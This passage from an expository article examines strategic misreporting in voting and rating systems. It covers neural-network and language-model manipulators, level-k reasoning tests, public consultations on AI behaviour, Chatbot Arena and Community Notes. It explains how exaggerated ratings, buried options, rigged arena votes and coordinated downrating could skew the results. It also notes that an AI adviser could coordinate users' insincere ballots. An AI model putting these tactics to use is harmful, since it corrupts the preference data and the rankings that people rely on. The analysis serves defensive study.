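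A ballot's profit is the voter's expected value from the result minus her expected value from a sincere ballot, with the difference divided by the gap between her highest and lowest values for the options. Suppose she values A at 0.9, B at 0.5 and C at 0.1, and C wins if she is sincere. A misreport that elects B has a profit of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5. One that ties B with C has a profit of 0.25, because the winner is then drawn at random. An insincere ballot that doesn't change the result has a profit of 0, and one that gives her a worse result has a negative profit. Holliday and colleagues averaged each network's profit over at least 4,096 elections and compared it with that of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

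| Rule | How it chooses | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Points by position | Large profits, with smaller networks than Stable Voting required |
| Plurality | Most first places | Large profits |
| Black's | The option that beats every other in a majority contest; if there is none, the Borda winner | Substantial profits, apparently because of its use of Borda |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores | Profits in two of the three kinds of simulated electorate |
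| Stable Voting | A refinement of Split Cycle that produces fewer ties | Very little with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | Little |
| Minimax | The option whose worst majority defeat is the narrowest | Little or nothing |
| Split Cycle | Drops the narrowest majority from each cycle and elects the unbeaten option | Little or nothing |

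The results depended on how the researchers generated the voters. When voters and options were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby options, no network learned to profit from manipulating Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. In the other two kinds of electorate, sufficiently large networks profited under all eight rules when given only the majority results. Adding the exact margins helped substantially only under Borda and Black's.

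Instant runoff offers many opportunities for manipulation, but they are hard to find. An ideal manipulator gains more under it than under some other rules, but networks with limited information gained little. Networks that knew only the sincere winner still gained 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information gained almost nothing or made losses. Adding options increased the ideal manipulator's profit but, like hiding information, reduced the share of it that the networks captured.

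Nanson's rule is another reason to doubt that computational hardness protects small elections. Manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but neural networks learned to manipulate it in elections with six or fewer options.

The Borda result matters most for AI training because, in the ideal case, a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) also links Borda count to rankings of language models based on users' votes. A rater who follows public debate may well know which of two answers most people prefer, which is the kind of information the networks exploited. But a rater in a pool of thousands has far less influence than one voter among 21.

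The networks also had advantages over people. They trained on many elections, each labelled with the correct answers, whereas Kube and Puppe's voters played only three rounds and got no feedback.

A larger network can represent a more complicated relationship between information and ballots, but this is different from reasoning more deeply about other voters. Networks of all 26 sizes faced a level-1 problem, because all the other voters were sincere in every election. To train a level-2 network, researchers would have to replace some of the sincere ballots with ballots from level-1 networks. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when all voters are strategic.

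### A benchmark for language-model voters

A language model can attempt a manipulation from a written description of the election, without special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how well models do this, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five options. The elections use plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. The prompt gives the model one voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order.

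A separate program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and records which ones would improve the result. By design, exactly half of the elections have at least one such ballot. Each election comes with four prompts. One asks for a sincere ballot, one asks for the best achievable winner, one stresses that honest voting is important, and one tells the model it is an expert in social choice.

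The benchmark counts successful manipulations separately from failed attempts. The table gives its main measures for three simple policies.

| Measure | Always sincere | Random ballot | Best possible ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the result, when this is possible | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Gets the best achievable result, when an improvement is possible | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Is insincere but fails to improve the result, when this is possible | 0% | 71% | 0% |
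| Is insincere when no ballot can improve the result | 0% | 93% | 0% |

It also records invalid ballots, how many places the winner moves up the model's true ranking, and whether the voters as a group end up better or worse off.

The paper describes a plan to collect 9,600 responses from four language models, but it reports results only for these three policies.

Random ballots provide a baseline for judging the results once they are available. In elections where manipulation is possible, a random ballot succeeds 30% of the time under instant runoff but 13% under Borda. A model that succeeded 30% of the time under both would show some skill under Borda but none under instant runoff. The last measure in the table can be misleading under plurality, where only first places count. A model that keeps its true favourite first but reorders the lower places is counted as insincere, although the change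 has no effect.

The benchmark tests level-1 manipulation at most, because the other four voters are always sincere and the prompt includes their ballots. Like Dellis and Kröger's participants, the model does not have to predict the other votes.

### Games that can tell levels apart

To measure how deeply a model reasons about others, researchers need a game in which different levels of reasoning lead to different choices. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows how an existing test fails this requirement. In the test, two players each claim part of a set of items, and both get nothing if their claims together exceed the total. Suppose there are ten items and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player responds by claiming the remaining three, and a level-2 player responds to that by claiming seven. A claim of seven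 could therefore come from a player who reasoned two steps or from one who didn't reason at all.

Zhang and Sarkar call a game level-K distinguishable if every level from 0 to K chooses a different action. Procedures for collecting views on AI behaviour can easily fail this condition. In the earlier example that averaged five people's ideals for an assistant's caution, the person with ideal 4 enters 4 at level 0, 0 at level 1 and 4 again at level 2, so an organiser would mistake her level-2 report for a sincere one. In the five-juror Borda election, no juror casts three different ballots at levels 0, 1 and 2. The A-supporters and the C-supporter vote sincerely at levels 0 and 1, while the B-supporters bury A at levels 1 and 2.

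Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game that meets the condition up to level 9. Five players in a circle each ask for an amount from 1 to 20 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player asks for 20, and players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. The sequence returns to 20 at level 10. Because the sequence sometimes rises, a model can't find the right answer by subtracting 3 every time.

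They also adapted three older games and tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on all four games, against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasons or gave 30 of the opponent's past choices, from which the model had to infer this. The table gives the range across the four models, using the least noisy set of past choices.

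| Correct choices | Told the opponent's level | Shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring game | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Demand game | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the opponent's level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step too early, although it calculated the individual steps correctly. The other three models usually got the right answer at depths that few people reach.

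Inferring an opponent's depth from behaviour was much harder in three of the four games. Models did better in trials where their written reasoning included what the opponent expected them to do. When the opponent did not reason strategically at all, the models often described its behaviour correctly but then responded as though it reasoned several steps ahead. In an election, an AI adviser with this tendency would overestimate how many other voters were misreporting.

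These tests show how far a model can reason when the task requires it, which may differ from how far it reasons by default. *CHBench* estimated the default depth of six older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, from their choices in 15 small games. The averages ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1 steps, and from 1.0 to 1.5 when the models had a record of earlier rounds. Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated about 1.5 steps for people, but they used different games.

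In the two-thirds guessing game, models can appear to reason more deeply than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study in which frontier models guessed about 18 and people guessed about 37. With a starting guess of 50, 18 is between level 2 and level 3. Teo's paper, a working draft, also tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, and the largest guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. This is less than one step from a starting guess of 50 but exactly two steps from 100, so the guess alone doesn't show how deeply the model reasoned.

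Reasoning deeply doesn't guarantee success either. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) asked more than 200 people and several language models to divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, with each state going to whoever visited it more often. People outperformed the models, even when the models supplied as many strategies as the people did. Deeper reasoning helped only players who reached the depth the game required. Those who stopped short or went further had no clear advantage over players with very simple strategies.

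### Language models as stand-ins for human voters

A developer could test an aggregation rule cheaply on a simulated panel before inviting real participants. But the panel would need the right mix of reasoning depths, because the mix can change the outcome, as it did in the averaging example. A panel of copies of one model is likely to be too uniform.

Teo found that each Qwen model concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Making a model's output more random widened the spread around its usual choice but did not reproduce the human mix of levels. Pooling models with different settings helped more, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. General-purpose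 models predicted average human behaviour better than models trained on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ.

Alignment training, which makes a model helpful and acceptable to users, may also make it worse at predicting how people behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, before and after alignment, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The unaligned version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment favours behaviour people approve of over behaviour such as bluffing and retaliation, and they warn against simulating voters with aligned models.

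However, their results limit this warning. In games played only once, the aligned version predicted people better in 57 of 71 pairs, and it won more comparisons in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. A consultation in which everyone votes once is closer to these cases, so the warning applies more directly to panels that vote repeatedly and see each result, as Puppe and Rollmann's participants did.

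Even for a single vote, the evidence is indirect because it comes from one-off games that differ from Borda elections. The games had only two actions per player, and people's choices in them were fairly close to equilibrium predictions. A model that predicts sensible behaviour well might miss the many voters in Kube and Puppe's Borda experiment who put their second choice first.

Researchers can improve simulated participants by fitting them to human data. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave copies of GPT-4o instructions to reason at different depths and found the mixture of these copies that best matched people's choices in one game. They then checked the mixture on variants of that game and tested it on 1,500 new games, drawn at random from a collection of 883,320 and played by 4,500 people. On average, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's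 actual choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.48 times as much as a standard cognitive hierarchy model did.

A developer could follow the same procedure with voting experiments, for example by fitting a mixture to one Borda election and testing it on others with different preferences. Testing on new cases is essential because Manning and Horton found that arbitrary instructions can also match one set of human data but fail on others. Until someone tests simulated voters this way, they are more useful for finding weaknesses in a rule than for predicting how many people would exploit those weaknesses.

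### If every participant had level-2 advice

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence on what happens when everyone has strategic help. It tested procedures that match participants with partners according to their reported preferences. The participants were language-model agents that knew everyone's preferences and could misreport their own. Under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, agents who misreported got better partners. Under another, EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even when a successful manipulation should have been possible. In the cases tested, some agents gained at the expense of others.

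In the five-juror Borda election, A wins whether all the jurors vote sincerely or all follow level-2 advice, but following the advice moves C from last place to second. This makes no difference to a developer who only needs a winner, but a developer who trains a reward model on the jury's collective ranking would train it to score C above B, although four of the five jurors sincerely rank C last.

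With averages, the outcome depends on what the advisers assume about the other participants. In the earlier example, people overcorrect badly if their advisers tell them that everyone else is at level 1, but the result stays close to the sincere average if the advisers also allow for level 0. Both assumptions are wrong once everyone has an adviser, because everyone is then at level 2.

A shared adviser could avoid this mistake by coordinating its users. In the 2-approval example, an assistant advising both B-supporters could have only one of them misreport, which would elect their favourite. The organiser would then face a coalition, and rules with no obvious manipulation for an individual often have one for a coalition. The worst-case hardness of finding level-2 votes would not protect a small jury from such an assistant.

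Advice would not always increase misreporting. In Veselova and Karabekyan's 20-voter elections, a cautious adviser who knew only a poll's winner would recommend voting sincerely under plurality and Borda, but an adviser who knew more about the poll results might not. Organisers who expect participants to use assistants therefore have more reason to keep running totals secret. Under a strategyproof rule such as the median, a competent adviser would always recommend reporting sincerely, and might discourage some of the pointless misreports that laboratory participants made.

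It is also uncertain whether assistants would agree to recommend insincere ballots. The benchmark's prompt about honest voting could help answer this, but nobody has yet run it on real models.

Unequal access to advice could do more harm than universal access. Dagaev and colleagues found that people hardly changed their strategies when language models joined the tournament, so participants without an adviser may not adjust to those who have one. In the five-juror election, C could win if only the A-supporters had level-2 advice.

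## Field evidence: public consultations on AI behaviour and open rating platforms

Two AI developers have each consulted about a thousand people on how their models should behave, and anyone can rate AI answers or fact-checks on open platforms. Researchers do not know these participants' true preferences, so they cannot count misreports as they do in the laboratory. But where the organisers have published their rules, researchers can work out the best level-1 misreport and what a participant would have needed to know to find it.

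### A constitution written by public vote

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to guide a model's training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced more spam.

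Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, 275 remained.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81, but if 90% of one and 30% of the other agree, it is 0.27. The organisers took statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

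Statements competed for a limited number of places, so a level-1 participant could have gained by burying, that is, by voting against a statement she found acceptable so that one she cared about more could take its place. But she would have needed to know which statements were close to the cut-off. Participants read in the instructions that the developer would use the rules to direct its chatbot, but the instructions didn't cover opinion groups, the formula or the limit of 95 ideas, so few participants are likely to have thought of voting this way.

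One vote could matter more than the size of the panel suggests. Each person voted on only 34 statements on average, so even if all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139. Roughly two-thirds of participants fall in one group on the published map of opinion, so about 90 of those votes would come from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.7225 (0.85 × 0.85) and just miss the cut-off. Changing one vote to "agree" would add about 0.009 in the larger group or 0.017 in the smaller, either of which would be enough to include the statement.

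Submitting several versions of the same idea would have been an easier tactic, since each version that passed would have given the idea more weight in training. The organisers merged similar statements, partly so that ideas wouldn't gain weight by accident. Anthropic's blog post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have represented majority opinion better.

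Most participants probably had little reason to misreport their views. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Participants would have had more reason to misreport on contested questions, such as whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights. The statement that it should and the opposite statement both failed because they lacked support across the two groups.

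### Rankings and ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI used a less mechanical procedure to review its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

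OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some of which a reasoning model drafted. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, taking into account safety policy and product plans as well as the public's preferences.

No formula connects the rankings to the final changes, so nobody can calculate the best level-1 misreport. The most plausible one is to rank the strongest rival of one's favourite response last and justify that ranking persuasively. But participants reviewed example responses, not the Model Spec itself, and could not have predicted how the reviewers would weigh their answers. OpenAI does not report what it told participants about how it would use their answers.

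A second use of the same consultation would have been much easier to manipulate. Participants had also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 for something the model should avoid to 10 for something it should do, and could write and rate criteria of their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combined these ratings into a score for comparing models. For each criterion it meets, a response earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. The researchers then rescale the total.

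The best level-1 misreport is to enter 10 or −10 for anything one cares about, which requires no knowledge of the other participants. Suppose a participant thinks a criterion deserves a 3. The table shows how many points that criterion contributes before rescaling, both when 15 others also rate it, at an average of 5, and when she wrote it herself.

| | She enters 3 | She enters 10 |
|---|---|---|
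| A criterion that 15 others also rate | 9.75 | 10.63 |
| A criterion that she wrote herself | 3 | 10 |

Exaggeration makes little difference to the shared criterion but more than triples the weight of the one she wrote, because participants did not see or rate each other's criteria. Her criterion would then count for more than a criterion that 16 people sincerely rate at 4.9 on average. Using the median instead of the average would not help, since the median of a single rating is that rating.

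There is no evidence that anyone exploited this. Participants probably did not know the formula. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a way to diagnose differences between models, and they invite others to find better ways to combine the ratings.

In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new responses. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. If misreports had severely distorted the scores, the scores should have predicted the new participants' choices poorly. But the test would not detect exaggeration that left the order of the responses unchanged.

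### Larger exercises

More recent projects have involved many more people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, producing the Community Alignment data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Someone might exaggerate a fear to attract attention to it, but no rule turns the survey answers into a decision, so there is no best misreport to calculate.

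Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together representative samples of Americans and Indians to discuss how AI agents should behave, with briefing materials that outside experts had checked for balance. Discussion may change people's preferences for good reasons, but it also tells them what others think, which a level-1 participant needs to know to manipulate the result. In Kube and Puppe's experiments with committees that voted by Borda count, manipulation became much more common once informed voters could see the other ballots.

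No project of this kind seems to have tested whether its participants misreported.

### Chatbot Arena

Developers chose who took part in these consultations, but anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. Users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a company or its supporters might use fake or bought votes to manipulate the ranking.

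Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated how many votes an attack would need by adding simulated votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. Earlier research had found that raising a model by one place could take more than 10,000 votes, because any particular model appears in only about 1% of contests. Min and colleagues found that hundreds could be enough. Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote on any pair of models can affect the others. In one demonstration, rigged votes raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

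This simulation shows what an attacker could do, but not that anyone has done it. The attacker faces only a level-1 problem, because the other votes come from the historical record. If two rival companies rigged votes at once, their efforts might partly cancel out or move a third model up or down.

The site hides the models' names, cancels votes when an answer reveals one, and checks for bots and unusual voting patterns. A daily limit on votes from each internet address would make an attack needing 10,000 votes difficult, but would do less to stop one needing a few hundred. Min and colleagues reported the problem to the site in September 2024. They tested several further defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones.

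These defences are not designed for a real user who likes one company and votes for its model whenever she thinks she recognises its style. She casts few votes, breaks no limit and has only a tiny effect on the ranking. But if thousands of users do the same, the ranking may be wrong even though the site has no fake accounts to remove.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. To prevent one political side from deciding what appears, its algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

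predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings, and its estimated helpfulness stays low. A note that people on both sides like gets a high helpfulness estimate. As a basic rule, X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

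Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some were "bad raters", who gave low ratings to notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When bad raters targeted only notes with one kind of bias, about 20% of raters could suppress all the helpful ones, and notes with the opposite bias were unaffected. If the other raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

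X tries to exclude unreliable raters by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well against moderate numbers of bad raters but failed once they made up about 12% of all raters, by which point they had changed the decisions that the filter uses to judge them.

Truong and colleagues call the raters who target one side "coordinated", but these raters never communicate in the simulation. They all rate down the same kind of helpful note and rate everything else honestly. Real partisans could do this without a leader or an understanding of the formula, by rating down any convincing correction of their own side. This would be level-1 manipulation at most. A defence that looks for shared addresses or newly created accounts would miss it.

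However, the simulation may overstate the danger from real partisans. It chooses bad raters at random, whatever their own bias, so the algorithm cannot easily attribute their low ratings to political bias. Real partisans would probably come mainly from one side, and the last term of the formula might then discount some of their influence. The percentages also represent many people. 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data would be nearly 58,000, although a group interested in a single topic might need far fewer.

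### Why sincerity is hard to observe

X published only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, but a low publication rate is poor evidence of manipulation, such as partisans suppressing good notes. Although Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated ratings, the algorithm in their simulation failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest and neither raters nor notes were polarised.

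A lack of suspicious patterns is equally poor evidence of sincerity, because burying an option looks the same as sincerely disliking it. A rating of 10 in OpenAI's data may come from a person who cares intensely or from one who cares a little and wants more influence. Anthropic removed invalid participants and comments, and Hitzig and colleagues removed unclear criteria, but such screening can miss a strategic participant who writes clearly and follows every instruction.

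Finding no manipulation is informative only if the method would probably have detected it. Bot detection might meet this condition for large, crude attacks. Researchers cannot detect individual misreporting unless they have separate evidence of what people want, such as answers the same people gave when their answers had no consequences.

### Protections and their costs to legitimacy

Random recruitment is a strong defence against organised campaigns. Suppose a campaign has 2,000 committed supporters in a country of 250 million adults. All of them could join an open vote, but a random panel of 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. But random recruitment doesn't stop individual panel members from misreporting their preferences.

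Random selection also excludes almost everyone who wants a say. Huang and colleagues note that the people whom AI systems harm most are well placed to recognise the harm, but a random panel may include very few of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI drew names at random from the whole population. Anthropic used screening questions to exclude people unfamiliar with AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English.

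Large panels reduce each person's influence if enough people answer each question. Anthropic's panel of 1,002 people averaged at most about 139 votes per statement, and about 17 people contributed to each prompt in the CoVal data. Large panels are still vulnerable when many people misreport in the same direction. If 30% of a panel enter 10 instead of 4, the average rises by 1.8, whatever the panel's size.

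Large panels also produce more answers than researchers can read. OpenAI found that researchers could interpret answers more creatively when they reviewed them themselves, but that this would not work well with many more participants. Its automated alternative could handle more people, but OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because it is harder to interpret.

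Keeping the rule secret makes it harder for participants to work out precise misreports, such as marking down a statement that is close to the cut-off. It does little to stop simple exaggeration, because a participant can guess that a 10 counts for more than a 3. Secrecy also prevents participants from checking how much influence they have, and lets the organiser choose a rule after seeing which result it would produce. The organiser could reduce this last risk by depositing the rule with an independent body before voting starts and publishing it afterwards, but participants in the next consultation would then know it. Publishing the rule from the start and hiding only the running totals would damage legitimacy less, but would also protect less against manipulation.

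Audits can show whether the organiser followed the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both released data from their consultations, so outsiders can repeat the calculations or try a different cut-off. An auditor can also examine decisions that affected the result far more than any one ballot. In Anthropic's consultation, for example, moderators left out 852 of the submitted statements. The Collective Intelligence Project made those decisions alone, using criteria set in advance.

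The data that auditors need can also help attackers. Min and colleagues built their simulation from votes released by Chatbot Arena, and Truong and colleagues used X's public code. Checking for repeat participants may require personal information that people would rather not give. An audit that flags unusual answers may also penalise sincere minorities. X's filter can do this when it ignores raters who often disagree with the published result.

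An organiser could learn more about misreporting by running an experiment within the consultation. A random half of participants would receive a full explanation of the aggregation rule, and the other half only the usual instructions. If the first group gave more extreme ratings or ranked popular rivals lower, the difference would show the effect of knowing the rule on people's reports, although it would not identify which individuals had misreported. But the explanation would also give the first group a better chance of influencing the result, and the organiser would have to justify this or exclude that group's answers from the final count.
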